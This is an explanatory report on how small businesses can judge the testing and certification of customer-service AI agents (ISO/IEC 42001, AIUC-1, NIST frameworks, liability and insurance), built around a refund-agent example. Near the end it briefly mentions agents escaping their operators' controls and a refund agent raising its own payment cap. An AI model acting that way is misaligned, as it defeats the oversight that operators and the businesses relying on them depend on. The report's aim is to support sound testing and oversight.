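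Scoring rules also affect the result. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The model's AUC there was 82% when each hospital visit counted once, but 75% when they judged every prediction on whether sepsis followed within four hours. A buyer who sees only the 82% figure doesn't know about either choice.

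### The case for self-testing

An integrator still has reason to test its own agents. It knows which tools each agent has, which instruction someone added last week and which fault turned up at another client. It can trace a wrong refund to a misread date and fix it the same afternoon. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, similarly says in GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* that developers "probably do know how to measure systems reasonably well", compared with many of the companies that use them.

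Vendors can also test their own agents faster than an outsider could. Zendesk can test and deploy a new model in under 24 hours using its internal benchmarks, according to OpenAI, which supplies some of the models. An outside tester would need a contract, access to the system and time to learn what the agent does. If the integrator changes the agent every week, the outsider's report will often describe an old version.

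Outside tests can also cost more than they save. In the example above, the integrator's preferred pass mark gives the shop an expected cost of $576. A perfect test, which would block every bad agent and no good one, would reduce that to $250. It is therefore worth at most $326 to the shop, enough for perhaps a few hours of a specialist's time. It would be worth far more to a bank whose false passes cost a thousand times as much.

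The threat of losing clients evidently still leaves many false passes. In VentureBeat's June 2026 survey, half of the organisations had released something that passed its tests and then failed a customer. Defenders of self-testing can argue that clients leave, tell others and sue after a false pass, so a vendor that wants to stay in business will test honestly. That argument is reasonable for a company with a few large clients who measure everything, but the kitchenware shop measures very little.

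### Air Canada's chatbot

Legal liability often falls on the company that uses the agent. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even after travelling. This was wrong, and the page the chatbot linked to had the correct rule. Air Canada refused the refund.

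In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's, and hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

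The decision doesn't mention who built the chatbot. Air Canada may have had a claim against a supplier, but that would depend on their contract. By the same reasoning, the kitchenware shop would have to honour its agent's promises first and argue with the integrator afterwards.

The sum is also too small to pay for much testing. Moffatt exchanged emails with the airline for months and waited until February 2024 for the ruling, and few customers would do that over a purchase as small as a casserole dish.

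### Liability caps and insurance exclusions

If the shop does claim against its supplier, the contract will probably limit what it can recover. Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) covers agreements that companies signed using its free contract templates. Of the agreements for online software, 99% capped liability at a multiple of the fees paid, and 96% set the cap equal to those fees. The share with unlimited liability for certain claims, typically extreme ones such as fraud or gross negligence, rose from 1.1% in 2025 to 10.2% in 2026. These companies all started from the same template, so their contracts are probably more alike than those in the market as a whole.

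Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites figures from the contract-data company TermScout showing that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, while 38% cap the customer's.

The cap may not matter much for the refund agent. At about $1,039 a month, a year's fees come to roughly $12,500, three times the $4,000 that a false pass costs the shop. The cap would matter if the agent leaked every customer's address or deleted the database, as happened at PocketOS.

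Disclaimers are a bigger obstacle than liability caps, because they can leave the shop with no claim at all. Common Paper found vendors adding clauses that make the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of AI output. Intercom's *Terms & Policies* gives no warranties or indemnities for such output and says clients should not rely on it without evaluating its accuracy themselves, including by human review. That is hard to do when the agent is meant to answer customers before any employee has read the message. Some buyers get better terms. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* describes sophisticated customers pressing for performance warranties and audit rights, and vendors resisting some of these demands. A 40-person shop probably lacks that bargaining power, although it might get a local integrator to agree to an acceptance test.

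Insurance may not fill the gap. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. They let insurers exclude injury, property damage or harms such as defamation caused by generative AI from a business's general liability cover. The exclusions define generative AI broadly, as any model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

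A wrongful refund causes no injury or property damage, so these forms would change little for the shop. An exclusion from the insurer Berkley is more relevant because it can apply to errors and omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional work. It removes cover for claims that arise from the use or development of AI. An integrator whose policy includes it might have no cover for the agents it builds.

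Nobody yet knows how common the exclusions will be. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected insurers to adopt the exclusions quickly but thought some would cover the risk for an extra premium.

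An integrator without insurance has more to lose from a false pass than an insured one, which should make it test more carefully. But it can't lose more than the company is worth, so larger potential losses don't add to that incentive. If an integrator with five employees and $50,000 in the bank causes a $500,000 loss, it will close, and the client will bear most of the loss. The client should ask to see the integrator's insurance policy, including the exclusions, before signing the contract.

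### Checks a small client can afford

The cheapest remedy is to test the agent on scenarios the integrator hasn't seen, such as the 30 that the shop could keep back until the day of the test. If an agent that scores 98% on the integrator's scenarios passes only 24 of those 30, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the integrator has probably fitted the agent to its own tests. The shop could conclude little from a score of 28, since an agent with a true pass rate of 98% would score 28 or lower about 12% of the time.

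Secret tests are no longer secret once the agent has run them, because the transcripts are then in the integrator's logs. The shop therefore needs new scenarios for the next release. Replacing ten each time with scenarios drawn from recent emails would be manageable, if the report separates the new ones from those the integrator has seen.

The shop can also repeat some of the integrator's marking, as was done with measurements in Gujarat. After the integrator has marked 100 transcripts, the shop picks 20 at random and marks them again. If the integrator wrongly passed five of the 100, the shop has a 68% chance of finding at least one of them. The integrator should know that the shop will check some transcripts, but not which ones.

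Delaying part of the payment may do more than either check. Suppose the shop holds back $3,000 of the integrator's fee for two months, then marks 100 random live conversations itself. The integrator loses the money if more than five are wrong. It would lose the money 94% of the time with the agent that fails 10% of conversations, and about 2% of the time with the one that fails 2%. This adds about $2,800 to the integrator's expected cost of a false pass. A pass mark of 48 then has the lowest expected cost for the integrator as well as for the shop. The integrator might raise its price, and it will want an assurance that the shop marks fairly.

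### A tester paid by the client

A client with more at stake can hire its own tester. On the evidence from Gujarat, the fee should be fixed in advance, high enough to cover the work, and independent of the result. The choice of tester matters as much as who pays. A tester that the integrator recommended may hope for more recommendations, and one that also sells repairs has a reason to find faults. If the manager who proposed the agent chooses the tester, the report could be lenient even though the client paid for it.

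Fifty shops on the same platform could split the cost of a $10,000 test and pay $200 each, which is less than the $326 that a perfect test would be worth to the kitchenware shop. A shared test would find faults common to all the shops, such as an agent that gives in when customers insist. It wouldn't show whether the agent follows one shop's rule on engraved chopping boards, so it would be worth less than a perfect test and could only supplement the shop's own scenarios.

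### Published results

Clients would need less testing of their own if they could read one another's results, but a vendor's contract may forbid sharing them. Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025) bars customers from publicly sharing information about how its services perform and from using the services for competitive analysis. Under such terms, a shop that found a 30% error in its resolution count would need permission to warn others publicly. The Michigan researchers, by contrast, published their findings on Epic's model, so hospitals elsewhere could compare them with Epic's figures. A shop could ask the vendor to remove the restriction, but a vendor with thousands of small clients may not negotiate.

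Vendors can publish their own results, but they will tend to choose the flattering ones. A useful publication would include the pass criteria, the number of tests and the cases left out, since the same 100 conversations can produce a 99% score or a blocked release, depending on how they are judged. The test scenarios should stay private, or the next version of the agent will be fitted to them.

### Singapore's paired testers

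Singapore has tried to build a market for outside testing. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the results. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and the applications covered ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve applications served the organisations' own staff and five served outside users. A person was involved in the work of 12 of the 17 applications.

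The rules excluded demonstrations and self-testing, two common ways of making a test easy. The application had to be live or intended for live use, and the tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed it. The pairs also had to test the whole application, not just the underlying model.

Participants found it hard to decide what to test. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to look for harmful content in applications for outside users. Nobody already had the right test data, so most pairs made their own, and many added deliberate attacks or simulations. The most popular graders were people and language models, and many participants warned that the models needed careful checking. AI Verify Foundation recommends testing the steps inside an application as well as its final output, and calls this necessary for agents.

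These lessons agree with much of what small firms can learn from their own tests, and the pilot shows that outside testers can test real systems. The pilot is weaker evidence that outside testing prevents false passes, because the participants volunteered, there was no comparison group, and the summary has no figures for how many applications failed or how many were changed in response to the testers' findings. Requiring a separate tester also doesn't settle who chooses and pays that tester, and the Gujarat experiment changed those arrangements.

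It is also unclear how much an outside test would cost. The pilot took "hundreds of hours" and involved more than 100 people, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. Some of that time went into working out methods that later testers can reuse. Participants asked for common standards, more automation and a way to accredit testing firms, which could make outside tests cheaper or at least easier to judge.

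The pairing continues in a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which began on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD. Singapore also drafted a voluntary starter kit for testers. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the kit's first version covered invented answers, undesirable content, leaked data and resistance to attack. It had no separate category for paying a refund to someone who isn't entitled to it, so the kitchenware shop would still have to bring its list of forbidden actions.

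## ISO/IEC 42001 and other certificates

A shop that can't afford its own tester may ask whether the integrator holds a certificate. The main international standard behind AI certificates is ISO/IEC 42001, published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO, 2023). CEN, a European standards body, adopted the text unchanged in March 2026, but companies don't have to follow it.

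ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how well a product performs. An auditor checking an integrator against it reads policies and test records and interviews staff, but the audit rules don't require anyone to talk to the refund agent.

### From scope to correction

The standard applies to organisations of any size, including sole traders. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), an Indian edition with identical text, sets out the requirements. The table applies the main ones to an invented integrator with 20 staff that builds agents for the kitchenware shop and other clients.

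| Part | What the standard requires | What the integrator might do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Decide which activities the management system covers, and write it down | Cover the design, testing and support of customer-service agents |
| Risk assessment | Set criteria for acceptable risk, then judge each risk against them | Rule that no agent may pay a customer who isn't entitled to the money |
| Impact assessment | Work out what the AI could do to individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse | Record that a customer may lose $60 if the agent wrongly refuses a refund |
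| Operation | Set criteria for processes, follow them and control planned changes | Ban changes to a live agent's instructions without a full test run |
| Internal audit | Check at planned intervals that staff follow the system, using impartial auditors | Have a developer from another project inspect ten past releases |
| Correction | Deal with a failure, find its cause, look for similar cases and review the fix | After one wrongful payment, check every client's agent for the same fault |

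The impact assessment could help the shop's customers most. Wrongful refusals save the shop money, so neither the shop nor the integrator has much reason to look for them. The standard requires the integrator to consider the customer's loss and take it into account in the risk assessment.

The rule on correction is useful because an integrator has many clients. If a shoe shop's agent gives in whenever a customer insists, the kitchenware shop's agent may do the same, and only the integrator can notice.

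Independent internal audit is harder for a small firm. In a firm of 20 people, the person who inspects the releases probably works closely with the people who made them.

### Release criteria without a pass mark

Annex A of the standard lists controls, which are measures for dealing with risk. The integrator compares its own controls with the list and writes a "statement of applicability", where it names the controls it needs and justifies what it includes and leaves out. It doesn't have to adopt every control in Annex A.

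The control closest to a release gate is A.6.2.4. It requires an organisation to define and document how it will test an AI system and to "specify criteria" for using those tests. A.6.2.5 requires a deployment plan and a check that the system meets "appropriate requirements" before deployment.

Under the guidance on the controls in Annex B, "release criteria" can include tests the system must pass, performance figures it must reach, trials with users and signatures from managers. The guidance also mentions acceptable error rates but gives no figure for them. The University of Edinburgh lecture *Implementation of 42001* notes that the controls on an AI system's life cycle set requirements for the process but leave many details undefined.

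Suppose one integrator requires 96 correct conversations out of 100 and no wrongful payments. Another requires 40 out of 50, on tests that a language model wrote from the agent's own documents. Both could get a certificate. An auditor could object if the second firm's risk assessment called wrongful payments unacceptable but none of its tests checked for them, because the firm's documents would conflict. But the auditor couldn't cite a number in the standard to show that 80% is too low.

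An agent that doesn't meet the release criteria may still go live, because the guidance is that the organisation should reconsider or manage the deficiencies. For example, an integrator could lower the agent's refund cap, record the reason, and release it. The auditor would mainly see that someone had recorded the decision, whether it was good or bad.

A single pass mark would make little sense in a standard that covers both spam filters and medical software. The guidance sensibly advises organisations choosing their own to consider how well the existing process performs without AI, much as the shop's criteria compare the agent with two employees. It also recommends tests that resemble real use as closely as possible.

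Even a rule with no numerical requirement would change how some companies work. Forrester, a research firm, reports a spate of calls about organisations that had launched new agents without testing them. To get a certificate, an integrator that worked this way would have to write down a test procedure and keep records of using it, or explain convincingly why it needed neither.

The controls on suppliers are difficult for a small firm to apply. Under A.10.3, the integrator needs a process to ensure that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI. Under the guidance, the integrator should also require a supplier to take corrective action when a component doesn't perform as intended. A firm of 20 people can require very little of the lab that trains its language model, but it can choose a dated model version, re-test after each change and keep a second supplier ready.

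A.10.2 is more useful to the shop because it requires the integrator to divide responsibilities among itself, its suppliers and its customers. The shop can ask for the document that records this division and check who is supposed to notice a wrongful payment. A.6.2.8 also requires the integrator's system to keep event logs while an agent is in use, which would help settle a dispute about what the agent did.

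### Certification for a firm of 20

The integrator hires a certifier, a company that audits management systems and issues certificates. The price depends largely on how many days the auditors need. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, sets these days according to how many people work on AI and what role the organisation has. Sensiba, a firm that sells audits, publishes the figures:

| People working on AI | Auditor-days, as developer or provider | Auditor-days, with several roles |
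|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 11–15 | 4 | 8 |
| 16–25 | 4.5 | 9.5 |

The count includes contractors and support staff, with part-time work converted to full-time equivalents. If all 20 people count, the integrator needs 4.5 days as a developer or provider. If it also uses AI in its own work, the certifier may decide it has several roles, which more than doubles the time.

The following steps come from the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that the Indian body NABCB uses to check certifiers.

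1. **Stage 1.** The auditors read the integrator's policies, risk assessment and other documents and judge whether it is ready. They write a report, which the certifier reviews before going further.
2. **Stage 2.** The auditors check whether the integrator follows its own policies and procedures. For the release gate, they might choose several past releases and ask for the pass criteria, the test results and the signature for each.
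3. **Decision.** Somebody who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The integrator must first correct any major failure to meet the standard, and the certifier must verify the correction. For a minor failure, an acceptable plan is enough.
4. **Surveillance.** The auditors return at least once a calendar year, the first time within 12 months of the decision. They look at internal audits, complaints, changes and how the integrator advertises its certificate, but needn't repeat the whole audit.
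5. **Renewal.** In the third year the auditors examine the whole system again before the certificate expires.

Daily rates vary, but at an assumed $2,000 a day, the 9.5-day first audit would cost $19,000. If each surveillance visit takes a third as long as the first audit, the audits would cost about $32,000 over three years, or $15,000 for an integrator that needs only the 4.5-day first audit. Preparation can easily cost more. An employee who spends one day a week on it for six months uses 26 working days, and somebody also has to do the internal audit.

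The shop doesn't pay this bill directly, but it will probably cover part of it through higher fees. For $32,000, the integrator could instead buy three outside tests at the $10,000 price assumed earlier for fifty shops sharing a tester. Those tests would reveal more about the agents it sells today, but the certificate also covers how the integrator will test next year's agents.

Auditors see only some of the records, and the rules require them to tell the client this. Suppose the integrator made 60 releases last year and skipped the tests for six of them. An auditor who picks eight releases at random has a 59% chance of finding at least one of the six. The chance is lower if the integrator chooses which eight the auditor sees.

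### Who checks the certifier

A company can print certificates without doing proper audits. Accreditation bodies such as NABCB guard against this by examining certifiers and approving those that follow the rules. Under an arrangement run by the International Accreditation Forum, businesses worldwide can recognise certificates from certifiers that the Forum's members have accredited (IAF, 2023). The accreditation has to cover the standard in question, and a certifier with long experience of factory quality systems may not be accredited for AI.

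Certifiers of all management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI (ISO, 2025). ISO/IEC 42001 had been available for about a year and a half by then, so the auditors behind the earliest certificates had no final rules for AI audits. BSI, the British standards body, notes that this is a new certification market (*BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025).

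Under ISO/IEC 42006, every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI. The audit team as a whole must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. For example, if a refund agent had paid hundreds of dishonest customers, the team should be able to work out whether the cause was a missing test, a waived failure or a change that nobody reviewed.

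Much of NABCB's checklist concerns conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise its client on managing AI, recommend specific solutions or carry out the client's internal audits. It also may not suggest that certification will be easier or cheaper with a particular consultant. If a certifier has performed a company's internal audits, a recognised safeguard is to wait two years before certifying that company.

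These rules prevent auditors from checking their own advice. The integrator still chooses and pays its certifier, an arrangement much like the one that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. The certifier must assess and document the threat this income poses to its impartiality, but an integrator that finds one certifier too strict can still try another next time.

The certifier must also have insurance or an equivalent, but according to a note in the rules, this isn't product liability. The shop therefore shouldn't expect the certifier's insurer to repay it for an agent's wrongful refunds.

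### A true certificate for the wrong agent

Suppose 14 of the integrator's 20 staff build customer-service agents and the other six maintain a document-search tool for law firms. The integrator gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope is "development and support of document-search systems". It then announces on its website that it is "ISO/IEC 42001 certified". The statement is true, but no auditor has looked at how the company tests refund agents.

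The integrator may have an innocent reason for starting with the search tool, which could be its oldest product and the easiest to document. The narrow scope also saves about $10,000 over three years on the assumptions above, because the first audit takes 6.5 days with six people in scope, rather than 9.5 days with 20.

The rules require the certifier to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The integrator could hardly certify its search tool but leave out the way it tests that tool, though it can leave out another product. A certified company also mustn't imply that its certificate covers activities outside the scope, but the certifier may not know what is said on every sales call.

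A platform vendor's certificate can mislead in a similar way. It may cover how the vendor develops its software for building agents, but not the integrator's instructions for when the shop's agent should pay.

A buyer can check most of this in an afternoon:

- Read the scope on the certificate itself, which must describe the activities, products and services it covers. A logo on a website isn't enough.
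- Ask the certifier for the certificate's status and scope. It must provide both on request, except in unusual cases such as a security risk.
- Look up whether the certifier's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.
- Ask the integrator for its statement of applicability and see whether it includes A.6.2.4 and A.6.2.5. The certificate has to identify the version on which it relies.
- Ask for the pass criteria and latest test results of the agent on offer.

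The certificate must also state that it doesn't authorise labelling products, processes or services. An integrator that calls its refund agent "an ISO-certified agent" is therefore misusing the certificate, and the shop can complain to the certifier.

### Evidence from older certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for a long-term comparison of certified and uncertified companies. The nearest evidence comes from ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO 14001 (environmental management), which have the same audit cycle.

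*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied about 3,700 American industrial facilities, some of which had joined ISO 14001, and found that joining improved compliance with government regulations. This is encouraging because obeying the law is different from keeping tidy records for an auditor. But the facilities chose whether to join, and managers who were already cleaning up may have been more likely to do so. The study tried to correct for this statistically, which is less convincing than assigning facilities at random.

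In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that didn't. The adopters were more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rate fell only slightly, and their total injury costs didn't fall. A certificate could produce this pattern by helping a company win customers without making its work much safer. The injury results are probably more relevant to a buyer of agents, because wrongful refunds, like injuries, are a harm that the certificate doesn't measure directly.

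Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada for *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*. Many employees treated the standard as a ceremony, with documents that satisfied the auditors but had little connection to daily work. Nine organisations are too few to show how common this is, but an integrator could pass an audit in the same way, with a well-written release procedure that its developers ignore when they are busy.

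Together, the studies make it plausible that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate somewhat improves the average company's conduct. But they give a buyer little reason to trust a particular integrator, because the buyer can't tell from the certificate whether the staff follow the procedures when no auditor is there.

### The accusation against Delve

Some certificates may not reflect a real audit. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (March 2026) reported that an anonymous whistleblower had accused Delve, a compliance software startup, of fabricating evidence and of sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks.

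The accusation concerns SOC 2, an accountant's report on a company's security controls, and ISO 27001, a management-system standard for information security. It doesn't concern ISO/IEC 42001. IANS treats the accusation as unproven. If it is true, many companies could be affected. In January 2026, Delve told Inc., a business magazine, that it had more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries. Delve had promised to use AI agents to do in days what normally takes weeks or months.

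Software can save time by collecting records and spotting missing documents, but it can't replace the auditors' own examination. Two auditors could complete an audit of 9.5 auditor-days in a working week, so a quick audit isn't necessarily bad. The certifier still has to report on stage 1 before starting stage 2, and someone other than the auditors has to make the certification decision. A shop offered an integrator's week-old certificate might reasonably ask which releases the auditors could have inspected.

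IANS warns that liability for a flawed certificate may fall on the companies that relied on it. Even if the integrator trusted its own certificate and the shop trusted the integrator, a customer whose data was stolen would still be harmed.

### A draft standard on testing

ISO is also writing a series of standards on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119. Part 3 covers verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does what its users need). ISO still listed this part as a draft technical specification in April 2026.

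The draft describes simulation, evaluation, and formal methods (mathematical proofs that software has a certain property). An integrator could use formal methods for the code that enforces the 30-day limit on returns, and simulation and evaluation for the agent's conversations. Because the draft is guidance, it may help the integrator design better tests without setting how many the agent must pass.

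ISO/IEC 42006 could one day contribute to certificates for AI products as well. According to ISO, certifiers can build it into wider schemes under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certification. Someone would still have to define what a good agent is for such a scheme.

### AIUC-1, a certificate with tests and insurance

Individual agents can already be certified under AIUC-1, a standard written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). When AIUC announced $15 million in funding, Fortune (2025) reported that the company planned to provide insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. AIUC's investors include a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models power many agents.

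AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, while separate audit firms examine the company's documents and write reports. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, for example, combines a structured audit with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. The *AIUC-1 Certification* page for Fin, a customer-service agent, lists six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

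The tests are much closer to a release gate than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group for online security, describes pre-audit checks for unsafe tool calls and harmful output. The tests recur every quarter, as do AIUC's updates to the standard. That is frequent for a certificate, but an agent that changes every week will change about a dozen times between rounds.

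ElevenLabs, which sells software for voice agents, holds an AIUC-1 certificate. *AIUC-1*, an unsigned wiki on ai-era.pages.dev, also names Fin and the automation company UiPath as holders. The Cloud Security Alliance announced that certified companies in its public registry can display an AIUC-1 mark there. The mark lets a shop confirm that a certificate exists, but it doesn't show how often the agent failed or in which tests.

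ElevenLabs has published the number of tests its platform went through, which AiNews gives as 5,835 across 14 categories of risk, including invented answers. That is an average of 417 per category. If the agent had passed every test in a category of that size, and the tests were independent, the upper limit on its failure rate for such attacks would be about 0.7%. This would be far stronger evidence than a small firm could gather with 50 conversations. However, the number of tests doesn't show how many the platform failed, and thousands of attacks written from a few templates would be much weaker evidence.

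These tests, like a test shared by many shops, can't show whether the kitchenware shop's agent follows the shop's own policy. The certificate could replace some of the shop's general security tests, so the shop could use more of its 50 scenarios to test engraved chopping boards and late returns.

### What AIUC earns

AIUC sets the standard, tests agents against it and decides which ones pass, and it can earn money from both the certification and the insurance that certification makes possible. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued debt paid the agencies to rate it.

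AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money when a certified agent caused harm. This is a better answer than most testers can give, but its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Suppose a doubtful agent would bring AIUC $40,000 in fees and cause $100,000 in expected claims. If AIUC pays all the claims, it loses $60,000 by certifying the agent. If another insurer pays 80% of them, AIUC pays $20,000 and still gains $20,000. A buyer could therefore ask what share of claims AIUC pays itself.

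The scheme also allows a close relationship between auditor and client. Sensiba, which sells AIUC-1 audits, tells companies that they will work with an accredited auditor throughout to gather evidence and identify gaps. Identifying gaps is a normal part of an audit, including an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The danger arises if the auditor also suggests how to fill the gaps and then approves the result, which ISO/IEC 42006 forbids. The buyer should also ask who accredited the auditor, since "accredited" has a definite meaning only if some body can withdraw the accreditation.

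The insurance could matter more to the shop than the certificate. According to AiNews, companies that use ElevenLabs' agents can insure against invented answers, unauthorised actions and leaked data, risks that some general policies now exclude. The shop would need to check whether the policy names it or only the vendor, whether cover continues after the integrator changes the agent, and how large the deductible is, meaning the part of each loss that the shop would pay. With a deductible of $5,000, the policy might help after a leak of every customer's address, but the shop would pay for each $60 chopping board itself.

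## NIST profiles, bank examiners and the law

An integrator that can't afford an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can download NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, for free. Following the framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it, so an integrator that advertises a "NIST-aligned" agent is relying on its own assessment.

### Two go/no-go decisions

The framework sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, lists 72 items under them.

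| Function | What a firm does | For the kitchenware shop's refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, roles and limits on risk | The owner decides who may sign a release and how much money the shop can afford to lose |
| Map | Describes the use, the people it affects and what could go wrong | The integrator notes that customers may lie about damage and that staff make unwritten exceptions |
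| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | The integrator runs the test suite and checks the graders |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks, and does it | The shop approves, holds or rejects the agent and plans how to switch it off |

A firm makes a go/no-go decision twice. The first comes after the mapping, when the firm should know enough to decide whether to build the system. The shop might find then that most of its refund requests are simple enough for a web form, which would cost less than an agent and which customers couldn't sway by insisting.

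The second decision is the release gate, the first item under "manage". The firm determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to deploy it, using the results from "measure" and the risk limits from "govern". NIST states that its framework doesn't prescribe those limits.

Two items under "measure" affect a self-graded gate. One calls for tests in conditions similar to real use, which polite simulated customers only partly reproduce. The other calls for regular assessments involving independent assessors or internal experts who weren't the system's front-line developers. A small integrator will find this as hard to arrange as an independent internal audit.

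### Profiles and overlays

Most items in the framework are general, because it has to suit every kind of AI. NIST makes them more specific through profiles, which adapt the framework to one technology, sector or use, usually by picking out the items that matter most and suggesting actions for each. The Generative AI Profile describes 12 risks of systems that produce text, images and other content, including confidently stated falsehoods, and suggests more than 200 actions.

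The Cyber AI Profile adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A small firm would mostly need the first.

An overlay is closer to a technician's checklist. It selects the controls that suit one kind of system from SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use, and adjusts them. NIST has proposed separate overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents. One control in the catalogue is "least privilege", which limits a user to the access a task requires. For example, the refund agent's login cannot delete records. If the refund agent also consulted a second agent that checks for fraud, the integrator would need a way to confirm that a message clearing a customer came from the second agent.

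These documents carry different weight, because only some are final:

| Document | Published as |
|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Final, January 2023 |
| Generative AI Profile | Final, July 2024 |
| Control overlays, including single-agent and multi-agent systems | Concept paper, August 2025 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| Profile for AI in critical infrastructure | Concept note |

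A concept paper describes what NIST intends to write, so an integrator can't comply with one. A draft gives a firm something to work from, but its wording can change after public comment. A contract that refers to a NIST document should give the document's version and date, and the firm should check whether NIST has replaced that version.

### A threshold for wrongful payments

The Generative AI Profile almost describes a release gate. Under "govern", it suggests that firms set "minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and review them when deciding whether to deploy.

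Suppose the shop applies this to payments to people with no right to a refund. About five such people write each day, or 150 a month. The owner decides the shop can afford to lose $150 a month to them. If the agent can refund at most $50 per request, $150 covers three wrongful payments in 150 requests, so the threshold is 2%.

The integrator then has to show that the agent meets this limit. At 95% confidence, that takes 149 tests with customers who aren't entitled to a refund, and the agent must not pay any of them. With the original cap of $200, the same $150 a month allows only 0.5%, so the agent would have to pass 598 tests, about 450 more.

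NIST's suggestion doesn't include any of these numbers. The owner chose the $150, the shop and the integrator chose the cap, and somebody chose 95% confidence. An integrator could set a threshold of under 2% wrongful payments, run 40 tests without a wrongful payment, and record that the agent met the threshold. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%, which could cost the shop about $540 a month even with the $50 cap. The profile warns against judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal assessments, but a firm has to decide whether 40 conversations are narrow.

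### From "AI" to "SI"

A shop owner who searches for NIST's newest advice on AI agents may miss it because the term has changed. On 29 September 2026 an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that the new term covers the same technologies, and the order didn't change the definition in federal law. In a federal document, "SI" therefore implies nothing about ability and covers both the kitchenware shop's refund agent and a spam filter.

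NIST updated its topic page the next day. *Super intelligence* (2017) has the new title but still links to the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. The institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Dickey says existing contracts don't need rewriting. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence", and a new definition could eventually differ from the old one. A new contract would be safest if it described the agent by what it does, for example "software that uses a language model to decide and pay refunds".

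### NIST's work on agents

In February 2026, while the centre was still called CAISI, it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards for agents. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expected it to cover security, agents' identity and permissions, their ability to work together, and testing. The first steps were mostly requests for advice. CAISI asked the public how to secure agents and planned April listening sessions with people from finance, health care and education. Another NIST centre published a concept paper on how an agent should prove its identity and how a company should limit what it may do.

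NIST has continued its work on agent identity. In October, Booth and three colleagues wrote *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series on the subject. Without its own identity, a small firm's refund agent might share a login with the head of customer service. The firm then couldn't tell from its records which of them paid a refund, and it couldn't block the agent without also blocking the employee.

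In the same month, CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice on agents that escape their operators' controls. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices may also apply to companies that use such agents.

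The practice most like a release gate applies after an incident, when the operator should verify and strengthen the measures that contain the agent before letting it work again. If the refund agent found a way to raise its own $50 cap, the integrator would have to fix that flaw and test the fix before switching the agent back on.

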